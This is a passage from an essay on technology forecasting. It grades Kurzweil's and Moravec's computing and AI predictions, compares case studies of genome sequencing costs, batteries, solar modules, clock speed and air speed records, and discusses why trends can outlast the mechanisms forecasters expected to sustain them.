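| 8-bit, skipping zeros | 8.3×10¹⁴ | 8 times higher | 24 times lower |

The last row applies only when at least two of every four consecutive numbers are zero, so the card can skip those zeros. For the same card, Moravec's forecast looks anywhere from half fulfilled to exceeded eightfold depending on the row, while Kurzweil's fails in every row.

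The 8-bit rows suit Kurzweil's forecast best, because from 2000 onwards his curve counts "neural net connection calculations", the simple sums that artificial neurons perform. He assumed that these would cost at least 100 times less than ordinary calculations, particularly on analog electronics, which represent numbers as continuously varying signals. His 2023 forecast for ordinary calculations was therefore at most 2×10¹⁴, only about four times the card's 32-bit speed. The remaining factor of 12 in his miss comes from the assumed 100-fold saving, because the card does 8-bit arithmetic only 8 times as fast as 32-bit arithmetic. This split is rough, since a graphics card already calculates much more cheaply than the Pentium processors Kurzweil used as his baseline. But it suggests that more of his miss came from the saving he built into his forecast than from his extrapolation of ordinary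 computing.

The 32-bit row is arguably the fairest test of Moravec's forecast, because he measured general-purpose computing and warned that specialised machines look more powerful than they are. He estimated Deep Blue's power at 3 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second) for chess but only about a thousand for anything else. AI chips are also specialised, and reach their highest speeds only when multiplying large tables of numbers. On the 32-bit figure, hardware in 2022 was one doubling short of his forecast, with most of the decade left.

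Switching to shorter numbers can also make progress look faster than it is. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found that performance per dollar for Nvidia's data-centre chips up to 2025, not adjusted for inflation, grew by 40.8% a year for 16-bit arithmetic and 31.3% for 32-bit. At those rates, it doubles about every 2 years for 16-bit and every 2.5 years for 32-bit. Even the 16-bit figure includes one change of format, because chips before 2016 had no 16-bit hardware and the researchers used 32-bit speeds instead. They warn that a popular measure of Nvidia's progress, which moves from 16-bit numbers down to 4-bit ones, shows nearly twice the growth they found.

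For example, the RTX 5090 offered about the same 8-bit speed per dollar at launch as the RTX 4090 had a little more than two years earlier. The specifications in NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090* list 3,352 trillion AI operations per second, about two and a half times the highest figure for the older card. But Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Blackwell architecture deep dive* explains that much of the gain comes from using 4-bit numbers, and that the new card is 27% faster on 8-bit numbers. Its launch price was $1,999, according to The FPS Review, which is 25% higher than the older card's.

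Two more adjustments count against both forecasters. The figures are all peak speeds from specification sheets, and real programs often run more slowly because the chip has to wait for data from memory. The prices also cover only the card. Adding the $400 that Kurzweil allowed in 2010 for the rest of the computer would lower every figure in the table by a fifth.

Adjusting for inflation makes both forecasts look better. US consumer prices roughly doubled between 1998 and 2025, so Moravec's $1,000 was worth about $2,000 in the 2025 dollars Epoch AI uses. With that adjustment, AI chips had already met his target by early 2023. For Kurzweil, the adjustment is a factor of about 1.8, which narrows the gap in early 2023 from nearly 300-fold to about 160-fold.

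Moravec did miss badly on memory, though people seldom mention it. He estimated that matching a brain would take 100 million megabytes, or 100 terabytes, and expected cheap machines to have that much because computers had always had about one megabyte for each MIPS. The RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes, about 4,000 times less. Ordinary computer memory costs less than the kind on graphics cards, but not thousands of times less. Moravec assumed that memory would keep pace with speed, but it fell far behind as chips became better at arithmetic.

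### Nanotubes, quantum dots and stacked silicon

Both men expected conventional chips to reach physical limits and named technologies that might replace them. Kurzweil wrote that Moore's law would end by 2019, when the parts of a transistor would be only a few atoms wide. He thought it "obvious" that the next technology would use three-dimensional circuits, like the brain's. His favourite example was the carbon nanotube, a tiny cylinder of carbon atoms that can act as a switch. He calculated that a cubic inch of nanotube circuitry would be a million times more powerful than a human brain. He also listed three-dimensional silicon chips and optical, crystalline, DNA and quantum computing.

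Kurzweil's 2001 essay uses nanotubes as an example of a mechanism, so their failure does little to refute it. His 1999 book made a firmer prediction, that three-dimensional nanotube lattices would be a prevalent form of circuitry by 2019, and this was wrong. In a 2020 comment under Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), a reader who had gone through the predictions wrote that nanotube chips were "not even on the horizon".

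The broader claim about three dimensions is harder to judge. By Kurzweil's own argument, growth could continue past the end of Moore's law only if a new technology took over. Three-dimensional silicon did arrive, but mainly in memory, including layered flash and high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips that most AI chips now use. Del Sozzo and colleagues report that Nvidia's first data-centre chips with high-bandwidth memory, in 2016, could move data more than twice as fast as the best of the previous generation. The transistors that do the arithmetic still lie mostly in a single layer.

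Price-performance thus kept growing after 2019 on conventional silicon, with some help from stacked memory. This counts against Kurzweil's claim that growth needed a successor to flat chips. A defender could reply that growth has been much slower than he forecast, as we would expect if the successor has not yet arrived. That may save his account of the mechanism, but it would mean he got the date wrong.

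Kurzweil also graded himself generously on when the stacked chips arrived. His 1999 book said they would be in common use by 2009, and in 2010 he marked this correct, citing image sensors and tiny mechanical devices such as motion sensors. The science journalist John Rennie disagreed in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, writing that stacked chips were still "very much a niche product". He cited a market survey that expected them to make up about a quarter of the memory market by 2015 but only 6% of the market for other chips. On this evidence, Kurzweil picked a technology that worked but expected it to be common several years too early.

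In 1998, Moravec expected conventional methods to last about another decade. He thought chips would probably include more and more single-electron transistors and quantum dots towards the end of that decade. These devices exploit the wave-like behaviour of electrons, which disrupts ordinary transistors at very small sizes. At the time they worked only near absolute zero, but Moravec expected them to work at room temperature once engineers shrank them to about 10 nanometres.

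The chips that met his target use neither. All the AI chips in Epoch AI's data rely on conventional transistors, and much of the gain came from arranging them differently. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that adding 16-bit hardware and then "tensor cores", which multiply small tables of numbers at once, raised Nvidia's 16-bit performance roughly tenfold.

Moravec's forecast came closer to requiring his devices than Kurzweil's did to requiring nanotubes, because Moravec gave the devices a definite place in his timetable. But he wrote that chips would "probably" include them and that progress "may" then speed up, and he said humanlike robots could arrive without molecular or quantum computers. He supported his forecast mainly with history, recalling that experienced engineers in the mid-1970s had listed good reasons why chips could not shrink much further, when research laboratories already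 had solutions. That argument requires only that some solution be found, so the devices are best read as illustrative.

### The route to human-level AI

Both men forecast more than cheap hardware. Kurzweil called computing power "necessary but not sufficient" for human-level intelligence and thought the most compelling way to get the software was to copy the brain. He expected researchers to begin by slicing and scanning frozen brains and, by about 2030, to send billions of robots the size of blood cells through the capillaries of living ones. In 2010 he cited the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland as an example of progress. Its researchers expected to be running a human-scale simulation of the neocortex by 2018, but they did not get that far.

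The models that now converse fluently learned mainly from text, and nobody had to reverse-engineer a brain to build them. Kurzweil had also mentioned learning from text, though he ranked it below reverse-engineering the brain. He wrote that computers would be able to read and understand documents by the second decade of the century, and that people could then have them read "all of the world's literature". He expected neural networks, combined with other methods, to do the reading.

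The same applies to Kurzweil's best-known date, 2029. He has a $20,000 bet with the software pioneer Mitch Kapor that by then a computer will pass the Turing test, which requires a machine to pass for human in conversation. IEEE Spectrum reported in 2010 that neuroscientists and AI researchers thought the date highly unrealistic, because nobody had more than a faint idea of how to reverse-engineer the brain. Their objection to the mechanism was sound, but the date did not depend on reverse-engineering the brain. The bet, which has elaborate rules, runs for three more years, so the forecast is still open. Kurzweil has said that if a machine passed in 2033 he would lose the money but his vision would be "essentially correct". That is reasonable if the alternative is that passing the test takes centuries, but counting a late pass as correct would make the forecast much harder to score.

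Moravec expected AI to advance in stages as robots gained computing power. A machine with 1 MIPS could follow a white line, one with 100 could follow a road, and one with 10,000 would be able to pick objects out of clutter. He blamed the field's slow progress on hardware, since most AI programs ran on about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990 even as computers in general became vastly more powerful. This was a minority view when he formed it. In 2004 Moravec recalled that his adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, had believed existing computers were fast enough and the field needed theoretical breakthroughs.

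Moravec pictured human abilities as a landscape that a flood slowly covers. Arithmetic lies in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving are in the foothills, and the peaks are locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction. In 1998 he expected the flood to cover the peaks within another half-century, so he dated full human-level ability to the 2040s, though he expected the hardware in the 2020s. Machines have not gained these abilities in the order he expected. He put conversation on any subject last, but language models now converse well while robots still struggle with many tasks that need skilled hands.

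He also got the economics wrong. He thought nobody would tie up a $20 million supercomputer "to develop one ersatz-human" when real people were plentiful, and concluded that AI would have to wait until human-level hardware cost about $1,000. Companies did not wait for that price. Epoch AI estimates that buyers spent about $60 billion on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025 alone.

Yet the same paper contains the reason they did not have to wait. Moravec observed that an animal has to learn everything for itself, whereas one machine can learn and pass the result on to any number of others. He predicted that large factory computers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the one in a robot, would process large amounts of training data under human supervision. They would condense the results into efficient programs and settings, which the manufacturer would copy into huge numbers of cheaper machines.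 Apart from the robots, this is a good description of how companies now train and distribute AI models. It also undermines his comparison with a single human, because a company that trains one model can sell its work to millions of customers. Kurzweil made the same point using speech recognition, noting that engineers spent years training one computer and anyone could then download the result in seconds.

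### Grading the predictions

Kurzweil's reputation for accuracy comes largely from his own figures. In the 2010 review he divided the 1999 book's forecasts for 2009 into 147 predictions and judged 115 correct. He called another 12 "essentially correct", meaning he expected them to come true within a year or two, which brought the total to 86%. He counted 17 as partially correct and only 3 as wrong. Luu, who has reviewed several futurists' records, notes that people often repeat the 86% figure. According to IEEE Spectrum, Kurzweil had earlier found 108 predictions in the same book and judged 102 correct or essentially correct, an even higher share.

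Armstrong split the forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements and had volunteers rate each one they took on as true, weakly true, undecidable, weakly false or false. Nine people volunteered directly, and a second group took part through the website Youtopia. In 2020 he repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019, and 34 volunteers gave 3,078 ratings.

| Graders | Year forecast | Statements | True or nearly true | False or nearly false |
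|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% (another 12% partially correct) |
| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | about 24% | about 65% |

Some of the gap comes from Kurzweil's lenient reading of his own predictions. He had predicted that people would create most text by dictating to computers, and he marked this "partially correct" while conceding that people did not dictate most text. The volunteers may have graded too harshly, since some may not have known about recent products. But the two groups that graded his predictions for 2009 worked separately, and both scored him far below 86%.

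None of these percentages measures skill very well. *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* instructed graders to ignore how specific or trivial a statement was, and the one they rated most accurate was that a human underclass would continue to be an issue. The number of hits also depends on how the text is divided into predictions. For 2009, Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true, so Kurzweil got credit for saying where the technology would not be used. Many of the predictions also follow from the same trend in computing and are likely to succeed or fail together, so they provide less evidence than 147 independent forecasts would. Nobody asked other forecasters to predict the same things in 1999, so there is no baseline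 for comparison.

Five of Kurzweil's statements about 2019 were judged false by every grader who rated them. All five concerned virtual reality, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images and convincing artificial touch. The reader who dismissed nanotube chips thought Kurzweil had overestimated how much hardware and biology would change, but that his forecasts about software, such as speech recognition and translation, had held up much better. Several of those software forecasts had come true only in the few years before 2020.

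Two of Kurzweil's failed predictions for 2019 came true a few months late. He had predicted that advances in technology would lead most teaching and most meetings to take place remotely. Graders counted both predictions as misses because they had to ignore anything that happened after 2019. In 2020, the pandemic led much of the world to move its classes and meetings online for a time, using software that had existed for years.

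## In which other technologies did the trend survive, and in which did it stop?

Chip density and cheap computing depend on the same industry, so together they are little more than one example of a trend outliving its expected mechanism. Genome sequencing and batteries offer more independent evidence, and in each field a US government programme published a target, a date and the technologies it was betting on. Processor clock speed, which also had a published forecast, stalled. The table covers these cases but omits the air speed record, which also stopped rising, because 1950s predictions about fast transport were too vague to score.

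| Target | Date | Expected mechanism | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human genome for $1,000 | about 2014 | Reading DNA directly, for example through nanopores (illustrative) | Illumina announced a machine in January 2014 that used a different method |
| Batteries at one fifth of the cost, under $100 per kilowatt-hour | 2017, for prototypes | Chemistries beyond lithium-ion (required) | Lithium-ion packs for electric cars fell below $100 in 2024 |
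| Batteries with five times the energy density | 2017, for prototypes | Chemistries beyond lithium-ion (required) | Not reached |
| Processors running at 19.3 GHz | 2013 | Faster transistors (required) | 5.5 GHz |

### The $1,000 genome

In early 2004, sequencing a genome the size of a human's (reading the order of its roughly three billion chemical letters) cost between $10 million and $50 million. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) invited researchers to cut that cost in two stages. Its *Near-Term Technology Development for Genome Sequencing* (2004) set a goal of $100,000 in about five years, and *Revolutionary Genome Sequencing Technologies* (2004) set a goal of about $1,000 in up to ten years. Cutting the cost 10,000-fold in ten years, from $10 million to $1,000, means halving it every nine months.

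Laboratories at the time copied DNA into fragments of many different lengths, each ending in a fluorescent letter, and sorted the fragments by length in thin tubes. Most researchers thought this method, Sanger sequencing, could not get much below $5 million per genome. NIH described two kinds of replacement:

1. **Sequencing by synthesis.** The machine builds a copy of a DNA strand one letter at a time and detects each letter as it goes on. It does this for a huge number of fragments at once. NIH expected this approach to reach $100,000.
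2. **Direct reading.** The machine reads the original strand without copying or labelling it. In nanopore sequencing, the strand passes through a hole about 2 nanometres wide, and a sensor picks up a different signal from each letter. NIH expected the $1,000 genome to come from this approach or something equally new.

The first grants followed this division. Those listed by NHGRI (2004), the NIH institute in charge, total about $38 million. Of this, $31.5 million went towards the $100,000 genome, mostly for sequencing by synthesis. The seven teams pursuing the $1,000 genome shared less than $7 million, and all worked on nanopores or other tiny devices for examining single molecules.

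The company Illumina announced a machine that could sequence a human genome for less than $1,000 almost exactly ten years after the call for proposals, as reported in MIT Technology Review's *Does Illumina Have the First $1,000 Genome?* (2014). The machine used sequencing by synthesis, so the approach that NIH had expected to reduce costs 100-fold had reduced them 10,000-fold. The first commercial nanopore sequencer followed in 2015, according to *Genome Technology Development Grants for the Human Genome Project and Beyond* by Jeffery Schloss, who directed the NIH programme. Researchers value nanopores for reading stretches of DNA that no other method had been able to read, but nanopores did not cause the fall in sequencing costs.

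Calling the forecast exactly right requires some caution because of what the price included. Genetic Literacy Project's *The $1000 human genome* (2014) pointed out that Illumina's figure assumed a laboratory running the machines at very high volume for four years. It also left out overheads such as electricity and the cost of analysing the results. These objections affect the date more than the outcome, since costs kept falling. NHGRI has tracked costs at the centres it funds since 2001, and DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs* puts the cost per genome at about $95 million in that year and about $500 in 2022.

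The other reason is quality. NIH ultimately wanted a genome assembled from scratch for $1,000. It treated "re-sequencing", in which a computer lines up short pieces of DNA against an existing reference genome, as an easier goal that researchers might reach sooner. Illumina's machine produced short pieces suited to re-sequencing, so researchers took the full ten years to reach the easier goal and longer to reach the harder one. When NHGRI announced the programme's last awards, Schloss said that "many challenges remain" with both cost and quality, according to Fierce Biotech.

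NIH clearly offered nanopores as an example of a possible mechanism. It called them the "most familiar model" for a 10,000-fold reduction but "almost certainly not the only way" to get one. It was more confident that the existing method, Sanger sequencing, had to be replaced, and it was right. The steepest fall in NHGRI's figures came in 2008, as newer machines took over. Schloss writes that the NIH programme helped fund versions of nearly all the newer commercial sequencing technologies, so this success, like the chip roadmap's, was partly a sponsor meeting its own target.

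### Batteries

The Joint Center for Energy Storage Research (JCESR) committed much more firmly to a mechanism. The US Department of Energy set it up in late 2012 with more than 150 scientists. According to JCESR (2019), its "stretch goals" were batteries with five times the energy density of commercial lithium-ion batteries at one fifth the cost, within five years.

Crabtree (2014), JCESR's director, wrote in *The Joint Center for Energy Storage Research* that lithium-ion batteries were improving by 8% a year in performance and getting 5% a year cheaper, and that such gains "cannot reach" a factor of five. At those rates, a fivefold gain in performance takes 21 years and a fivefold fall in cost takes 31. JCESR therefore worked only on alternatives to the lithium-ion design, in which lithium ions move in and out of gaps in the solid materials at either end of the battery. The alternatives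 included replacing lithium with magnesium, whose ions carry twice the charge, and storing energy in liquids. JCESR later chose two designs to prototype, a lithium-sulfur battery for vehicles and an organic liquid battery for the grid. McMahon, in *Argonne Settles On Two Most Promising Successors To Lithium Ion Battery*, reports that these batteries had to cost less than $100 per kilowatt-hour once manufacturers scaled them up.

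Neither design has displaced lithium-ion, which became cheap without them. McKerracher, of the research firm BloombergNEF, gives average lithium-ion pack prices of $1,474 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 and $108 in 2025. That is a fall of about 16% a year, three times the rate Crabtree used. BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025) puts packs for electric cars at $99, below $100 for the second year.

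At 16% a year, a fivefold fall takes about nine years, so Crabtree was right that lithium-ion could not achieve that in five. But his argument for ignoring lithium-ion depended on the 5% figure, which was far too low. With a better estimate of the trend, he would have judged the mechanism better. He had also noticed that lithium-ion had the advantage of attracting far more researchers, because even a 5% improvement was worth a lot in such a large market.

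The date is harder to score. Car packs fell below $100 seven years after JCESR's deadline, but JCESR had promised only prototypes that would be cheap when mass-produced. Lithium-ion took about twenty years to go from concept to market, so a successful prototype in 2017 might well have reached customers later than 2024.

Prices have since risen a little. Kothari reports in *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time* that BloombergNEF's 2026 average is $117, up 5%, with car packs at $104 and packs for stationary storage at $89. This was only the second annual increase since 2010. Tariffs and high demand for storage pushed prices up. Overcapacity and fierce competition among Chinese manufacturers had earlier helped to push them down, so some of the fall to 2025 reflected thin profits instead of better technology. But nominal prices understate the real fall, because US consumer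 prices have risen by roughly 40% since 2012. Even the 2026 average is worth less than $85 in 2012 dollars, comfortably within the target.

The energy target was missed, as no battery in mass production stores five times as much energy for its weight or volume as the lithium-ion batteries of 2012. Batteries became cheaper partly by giving up energy density. BloombergNEF credits much of the recent fall in price to lithium iron phosphate batteries, which store less energy per kilogram than nickel-based ones but averaged $81 per kilowatt-hour in 2025, compared with $128. JCESR had treated low cost and high energy density as a single goal that required a new chemistry. Manufacturers achieved low cost with the old chemistry, but high energy density may still require a new one.

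### Solar modules

Solar power is probably the best-known candidate for this list, but its price fell too slowly to meet the target date. In 1975 the US government began a project at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory to bring solar modules down to 50 cents per watt, in 1975 dollars, by the mid-1980s. Its engineers hoped to save money by growing silicon directly in thin ribbons instead of sawing it from blocks. Others expected thin films of cheaper materials to replace ordinary silicon altogether. Modules did reach the target price, but not until around 2010, about 25 years late, and manufacturers still make nearly all of them from sawn crystalline silicon.

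### Why clock speed stopped

Growth in clock speed once looked as dependable as growth in chip density. Intel's fastest desktop processors went from 33 MHz in 1990 to 1 GHz in 2000, doubling about every two years. Intel then expected to reach 10 GHz by about 2011, and the 2001 chip roadmap implied the same speed by about 2010. The Pentium 4 reached 3.8 GHz in late 2004, but Intel had just cancelled a 4 GHz version, and its next main design ran at a lower clock speed. Twenty years later, the fastest desktop processors could run at a little over 6 GHz in short bursts, a doubling time of about 28 years.

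The cause was heat. Each time a transistor switches, it charges or discharges a small amount of capacitance, so the power it uses is roughly proportional to

C × V² × f,

where C is the capacitance, V the voltage and f the clock speed. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when engineers shrink a transistor and lower its voltage in proportion. The table shows one generation of shrinking, in which every length falls by a factor of 1.4 and twice as many transistors fit into the same area.

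| | Voltage falls with size | Voltage stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Capacitance | ÷ 1.4 | ÷ 1.4 |
| Voltage squared | ÷ 2 | unchanged |
| Clock speed | × 1.4 | × 1.4 |
| Power per transistor | ÷ 2 | unchanged |
| Transistors per unit of area | × 2 | × 2 |
| Heat per unit of area | unchanged | × 2 |

As long as the voltage could fall, chipmakers could raise clock speeds without producing more heat. They reduced the voltage from 5 volts in the 1980s to little more than 1 volt in the early 2000s, which by itself cut the energy of each switch about 17-fold. They could not go much further because a transistor turns on at a certain threshold voltage, and keeping it fast at a lower supply voltage requires lowering the threshold too. But a transistor with a low threshold never turns off completely. The leaking current grows tenfold for every 60 to 100 millivolts taken off the threshold, so lowering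 it by a fifth of a volt multiplies the leakage at least a hundredfold in each of the chip's millions of transistors. Temperature sets the 60-millivolt minimum, and shrinking the transistor does not change it.

With the voltage no longer falling, heat per unit of area would have doubled each generation if clock speeds had kept rising. Even at a constant clock speed, it would have risen by 40%, so designers also had to keep parts of each chip idle or slow.

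A 10 GHz processor was physically possible. Enthusiasts have run ordinary processors at more than 8 GHz by cooling them with liquid nitrogen or helium. But each extra gigahertz produced more heat, and manufacturers stopped raising speeds when removing that heat became too expensive. Buyers still wanted faster processors. Manufacturers instead put several slower processors, or "cores", on each chip, which helps only when a program can split up its work.

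The roadmap tied clock speed to transistor speed. That made sense while the voltage was falling, but once the voltage stopped falling, a faster transistor no longer meant a faster clock. The half-pitch forecast held up better because printing finer lines did not depend on lowering the voltage.

### Why aircraft stopped getting faster

A propeller-driven Messerschmitt set the world air speed record at 755 km/h in 1939. In 1965 a Lockheed YF-12 jet reached 3,331 km/h. The record had doubled about every 12 years, and extending that trend would have put aircraft at orbital speed, about 28,000 km/h, around 2002. But in 1976 the SR-71 spy plane, a close relative of the YF-12, raised the record by only 6%, to 3,530 km/h, where it still stands.

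Until then the trend had survived several changes of mechanism. The essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes three or four generations of engine, each improving until it neared its limits and a better one took over. It calls the last generation ramjets, which compress incoming air using the aircraft's own speed instead of a spinning compressor, but the SR-71's engines were turbojets that worked partly like ramjets at full speed. No further generation followed for aircraft of this kind, which the essay attributes to a lack of economic and regulatory will.

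Physics had made the next step difficult. Air that an aircraft brings to a stop heats up by about

v² / 2c,

where v is the aircraft's speed and c is the heat capacity of air, roughly 1,000 joules per kilogram per degree. At the SR-71's record speed of 980 metres per second, this comes to about 480°C. High-altitude air starts at around −56°C, so it reached about 420°C, and Lockheed had to build most of the aircraft from titanium because aluminium would have weakened. Doubling the speed roughly quadruples the heating, to temperatures far beyond what titanium can stand.

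However, engineers had already built a faster aircraft, the X-15, a rocket plane with a heat-resistant nickel-alloy skin. It carried a pilot at 7,274 km/h in 1967, twice the SR-71's speed, but does not hold the official record because it had to be dropped from a bomber. It could sustain such speeds for only a few minutes, and at enormous cost.

Few customers wanted to pay for faster aircraft. Satellites could photograph enemy territory without risking a pilot, and missiles had made speed a poor defence for bombers. Airlines had even less reason to pursue higher speeds. A 6,000 km flight, ignoring take-off and landing, takes about 6 hours 40 minutes at 900 km/h and 2 hours 50 minutes at the speed of Concorde, the supersonic airliner. Doubling Concorde's speed would save less than another hour and a half and make aerodynamic heating much worse. The United States also banned civil supersonic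 flight over land in 1973 because of sonic booms. Only 14 Concordes entered airline service, and the last retired in 2003.

This trend ended well short of any absolute limit because demand was lacking, and the rising cost of heat-resistant aircraft made it easy to stop. An engineer who knew all about engines could have failed to foresee this. *The Perils of Extrapolation* (Frase, 2011) quotes the novelist Charles Stross, who notes that people around 1950 tended to imagine a future of faster transport, but that the big improvements came in computing.

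### Why famous trends are a poor sample

We can't tell from these cases how often trends survive, because they are not a random sample. People began to speak of "Moore's law" only after the number of components on a chip had kept doubling for several years. The air speed record kept doubling for a quarter of a century, but no famous law describes it. Dennard scaling is an exception because it has a name even though it stopped, but it is much less widely known than Moore's law.

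*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* presents a "Hall of Fame" of trends that forecasters wrongly expected to level off: falling birth rates, solar deployment (which the International Energy Agency repeatedly underestimated) and METR's measurements of AI time horizons. The list shows that trends can outlast predictions of their end. But it includes only trends that continued, so a reader can't use it to estimate the chance that the next one will.

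A simple calculation shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose people are k times as likely to remember a trend that survived as one that stopped. Then

odds of survival among remembered trends = k × odds of survival among all trends.

Let k be how many times as likely a trend that survived is to be remembered as one that stopped. If four out of five remembered trends survived, the odds of survival are 4 to 1 among remembered trends and 4/k to 1 among all trends. That means about 29% of all trends survived if k is 10, and about 67% if k is 2. Nobody knows the value of k, so the list of remembered trends can't show whether survival is rare or common.

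Lists of failures have the opposite bias, and a single hand-picked plateau is no better a guide than a hand-picked success. Frase used the plateau in transport speed to argue that microprocessors were probably on an S-curve too, but gave no date for the slowdown, and the number of transistors on a chip kept growing for years afterwards.

People also select which quantity to count. When clock speed stalled, manufacturers began to advertise the number of cores, and technology writers could still correctly report that computers were improving quickly, even though a forecast of clock speed had failed. Someone looking back at JCESR's goals can find a success by picking battery price or a failure by picking energy density. A fair count has to include every trend and quantity chosen at some past date, before anyone knew the results, even those that nobody remembers. Statistical studies of large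 samples of technologies come closer to this than any collection of famous cases.

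## Why can a trend outlast the technology expected to sustain it?

A trend can outlast its expected mechanism for at least four reasons. Many methods may lead to the same result, or the quantity being tracked may combine many small improvements. Funding may shift to a replacement once the old method falters, and a whole industry may plan around the same target. These causes often work together, but they don't all sustain the same trends.

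### Many routes to one result

A technology needs only one route that works. *Technology Forecasting* argues that pessimists often attack one route as if it were the only one. A critic could have correctly told the Wright brothers that their methods would never reproduce bird flight, but people did not need to fly like birds. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme both pursued several difficult approaches in parallel because only one had to succeed.

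If there are n independent routes and each has a chance p of working, the chance that at least one works is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

With five routes that each have a 30% chance, this gives 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. A forecaster who names one of the five will still be wrong about it 70% of the time. The chance that the named route fails and at least one of the other four works is

0.7 × (1 − 0.7⁴) ≈ 53%.

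So even a forecaster who knew the odds perfectly would most likely get the trend right and the mechanism wrong.

The calculation assumes that the routes fail independently. If there is also a 20% chance of a shared obstacle that defeats them all, the chance of success falls to 0.8 × 83%, or about 67%. Ten routes would raise it only to 78%, and no number of routes could raise it above 80%. Processor clock speed ran into a shared obstacle because every design built from ordinary silicon transistors faced the same problem with voltage and heat.

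*Technology Forecasting* accepts that pessimism is reasonable when a law of physics rules out every route or when one step has only one plausible solution. For example, one way to design human genomes is repeated embryo selection, which depends on turning stem cells into eggs and sperm and back again, and there is probably only one effective procedure for that. Chemists can build DNA from scratch in many ways, so *Technology Forecasting* favors synthesis even though embryo selection had a head start. A forecast like this tests the argument better than the Manhattan Project or Apollo, which had almost unlimited money and are famous because they succeeded.

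Most industries have to divide a limited budget, so adding routes can make each one less likely to work. If ten routes each have a 15% chance, the chance of at least one success is 80%, compared with 83% for five routes at 30%. Some evidence suggests that rival technologies slow each other down. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) studied 25 technologies in six markets and found that as the number of competing technologies grew, each improved in smaller steps with longer waits between them. But the best product on the market could still improve faster, because buyers can switch to whichever technology is ahead.

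A route can also work in the laboratory without replacing the established technology. The engineer Fabian Pease recalls that researchers used electron beams to draw lines less than 100 nanometres wide in 1960 and a 10-nanometre feature three years later. Neither electron beams nor X-rays displaced ultraviolet light, despite their better resolution, and Pease concludes that a newcomer has to be ten times better than an established technology to replace it. This rule of thumb helps explain the success of immersion lithography, which improved the existing machines instead of competing with them. A forecaster counting routes should therefore give more weight to those that can reuse the industry's equipment and skills.

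### Many small improvements

If a quantity is the product of several factors, its growth rate on a logarithmic scale is the sum of theirs:

growth of Q = growth of factor 1 + growth of factor 2 + …

Kurzweil gives the example of a better type of circuit, more efficient wiring and a processor that starts one instruction before finishing the last. Each multiplies the speed of a computer independently of the others. Losing one source of growth therefore slows the trend without ending it. If the lost source supplied a share s of the growth, the doubling time rises from T to

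T / (1 − s).

Moore's 1975 forecast follows this pattern. He expected growth to slow by about half, so he lengthened his predicted doubling time from one year to two.

A trend with many sources of growth should slow gradually as it loses them, while a trend with only one can stop abruptly. If a quantity doubles every two years and has five equally important sources of growth, losing one lengthens the doubling time to two and a half years. The quantity then grows 16-fold in a decade instead of 32-fold, which can still ruin a plan. If nothing replaces the lost sources, the doubling time rises to 3.3 years after the second loss, 5 after the third and 10 after the fourth.

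A technology's past record gives some idea of how it will improve. Sood and colleagues found that technologies with many past improvements tended to keep improving in small, frequent steps, while those with long average waits between improvements tended to keep improving in large steps. Extrapolating over a few years should be safer for the first group, because the forecast will be only slightly off if one small step doesn't arrive when expected.

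However, some quantities depend on their weakest part instead of the product of all their parts, so improving the other parts doesn't help. A more powerful engine could not make an aircraft much faster once the airframe was close to overheating. Factors can also share a cause. The speed and efficiency of chips both depended on falling voltage, so a forecaster who counted them as separate sources of growth would have been too confident.

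### Money moves when the old method falters

In the mid-1970s, chips held about ten thousand components and their finest details were about 3 micrometres across. Moravec recalls that experienced engineers wrote many articles warning that progress was nearly over. They listed at least seven problems:

- The details were barely larger than the wavelength of the light used to print them.
- Each component contained so few impurity atoms that random variation would soon spoil most of them.
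- Strong electric fields made atoms creep through the crystal.
- Wires were getting close enough to disturb each other's signals.
- Chips would soon produce too much heat.
- They would need too many external connections.
- Radiation was erasing small memory cells.

Progress continued because engineers dealt with all of these problems. They used shorter-wavelength light, placed impurities more precisely, lowered voltages, and developed better insulators, heat sinks and packaging. According to Moravec, many solutions had existed in research laboratories for years, but factory engineers were busy perfecting established processes and had barely noticed them. Once the need became urgent, companies moved enormous resources into turning them into products.

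So the chance p in the formula is not fixed. While the old method still works, nobody has much reason to fund a replacement, so every candidate looks weak. If extra money raises each of five routes' chance of working from 30% to 50%, the chance that at least one works rises from 83% to 97%. A forecaster who judges replacements by their progress before anyone needs them will tend to underrate them.

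The pessimists of the 1970s still had a reasonable case. A chipmaker had to solve all seven problems, and if each had an 83% chance of being solved, the chance of solving them all was only 28%. The trend had a better than even chance of continuing only if each problem had about a 91% chance of being solved. Either the problems were easier than they looked or the industry was lucky, and we can't tell which from an account written afterwards.

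In 1996, Moravec used the same argument to dismiss a new round of articles warning that progress in electronics might end within a decade. Engineers worried about the cost of factories, electrons leaking through tiny transistors, crowded wiring and heat. He was right that chips would keep getting denser. But about eight years later, heat stopped the growth of clock speed, so the warnings were right about one of the industry's most important trends.

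Money also can't help if no workable idea exists. Chipmakers had plenty to spend on higher clock speeds, but they spent it on extra cores instead, because buyers ultimately wanted faster computing. So incentives should sustain progress in what customers value more reliably than progress in any particular measure of it. They do little when demand is weak, as it was for faster aircraft.

### Shared targets

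A chipmaker needs light sources, lenses, resists, masks and wafers to be ready for the same generation of chips. A company that develops a better lens two years early may have nobody to sell it to, because the matching resist does not exist yet. If it is two years late, its customers may have gone elsewhere. A published roadmap gives every supplier the same date to aim for, and their combined investment makes the forecast more likely to come true.

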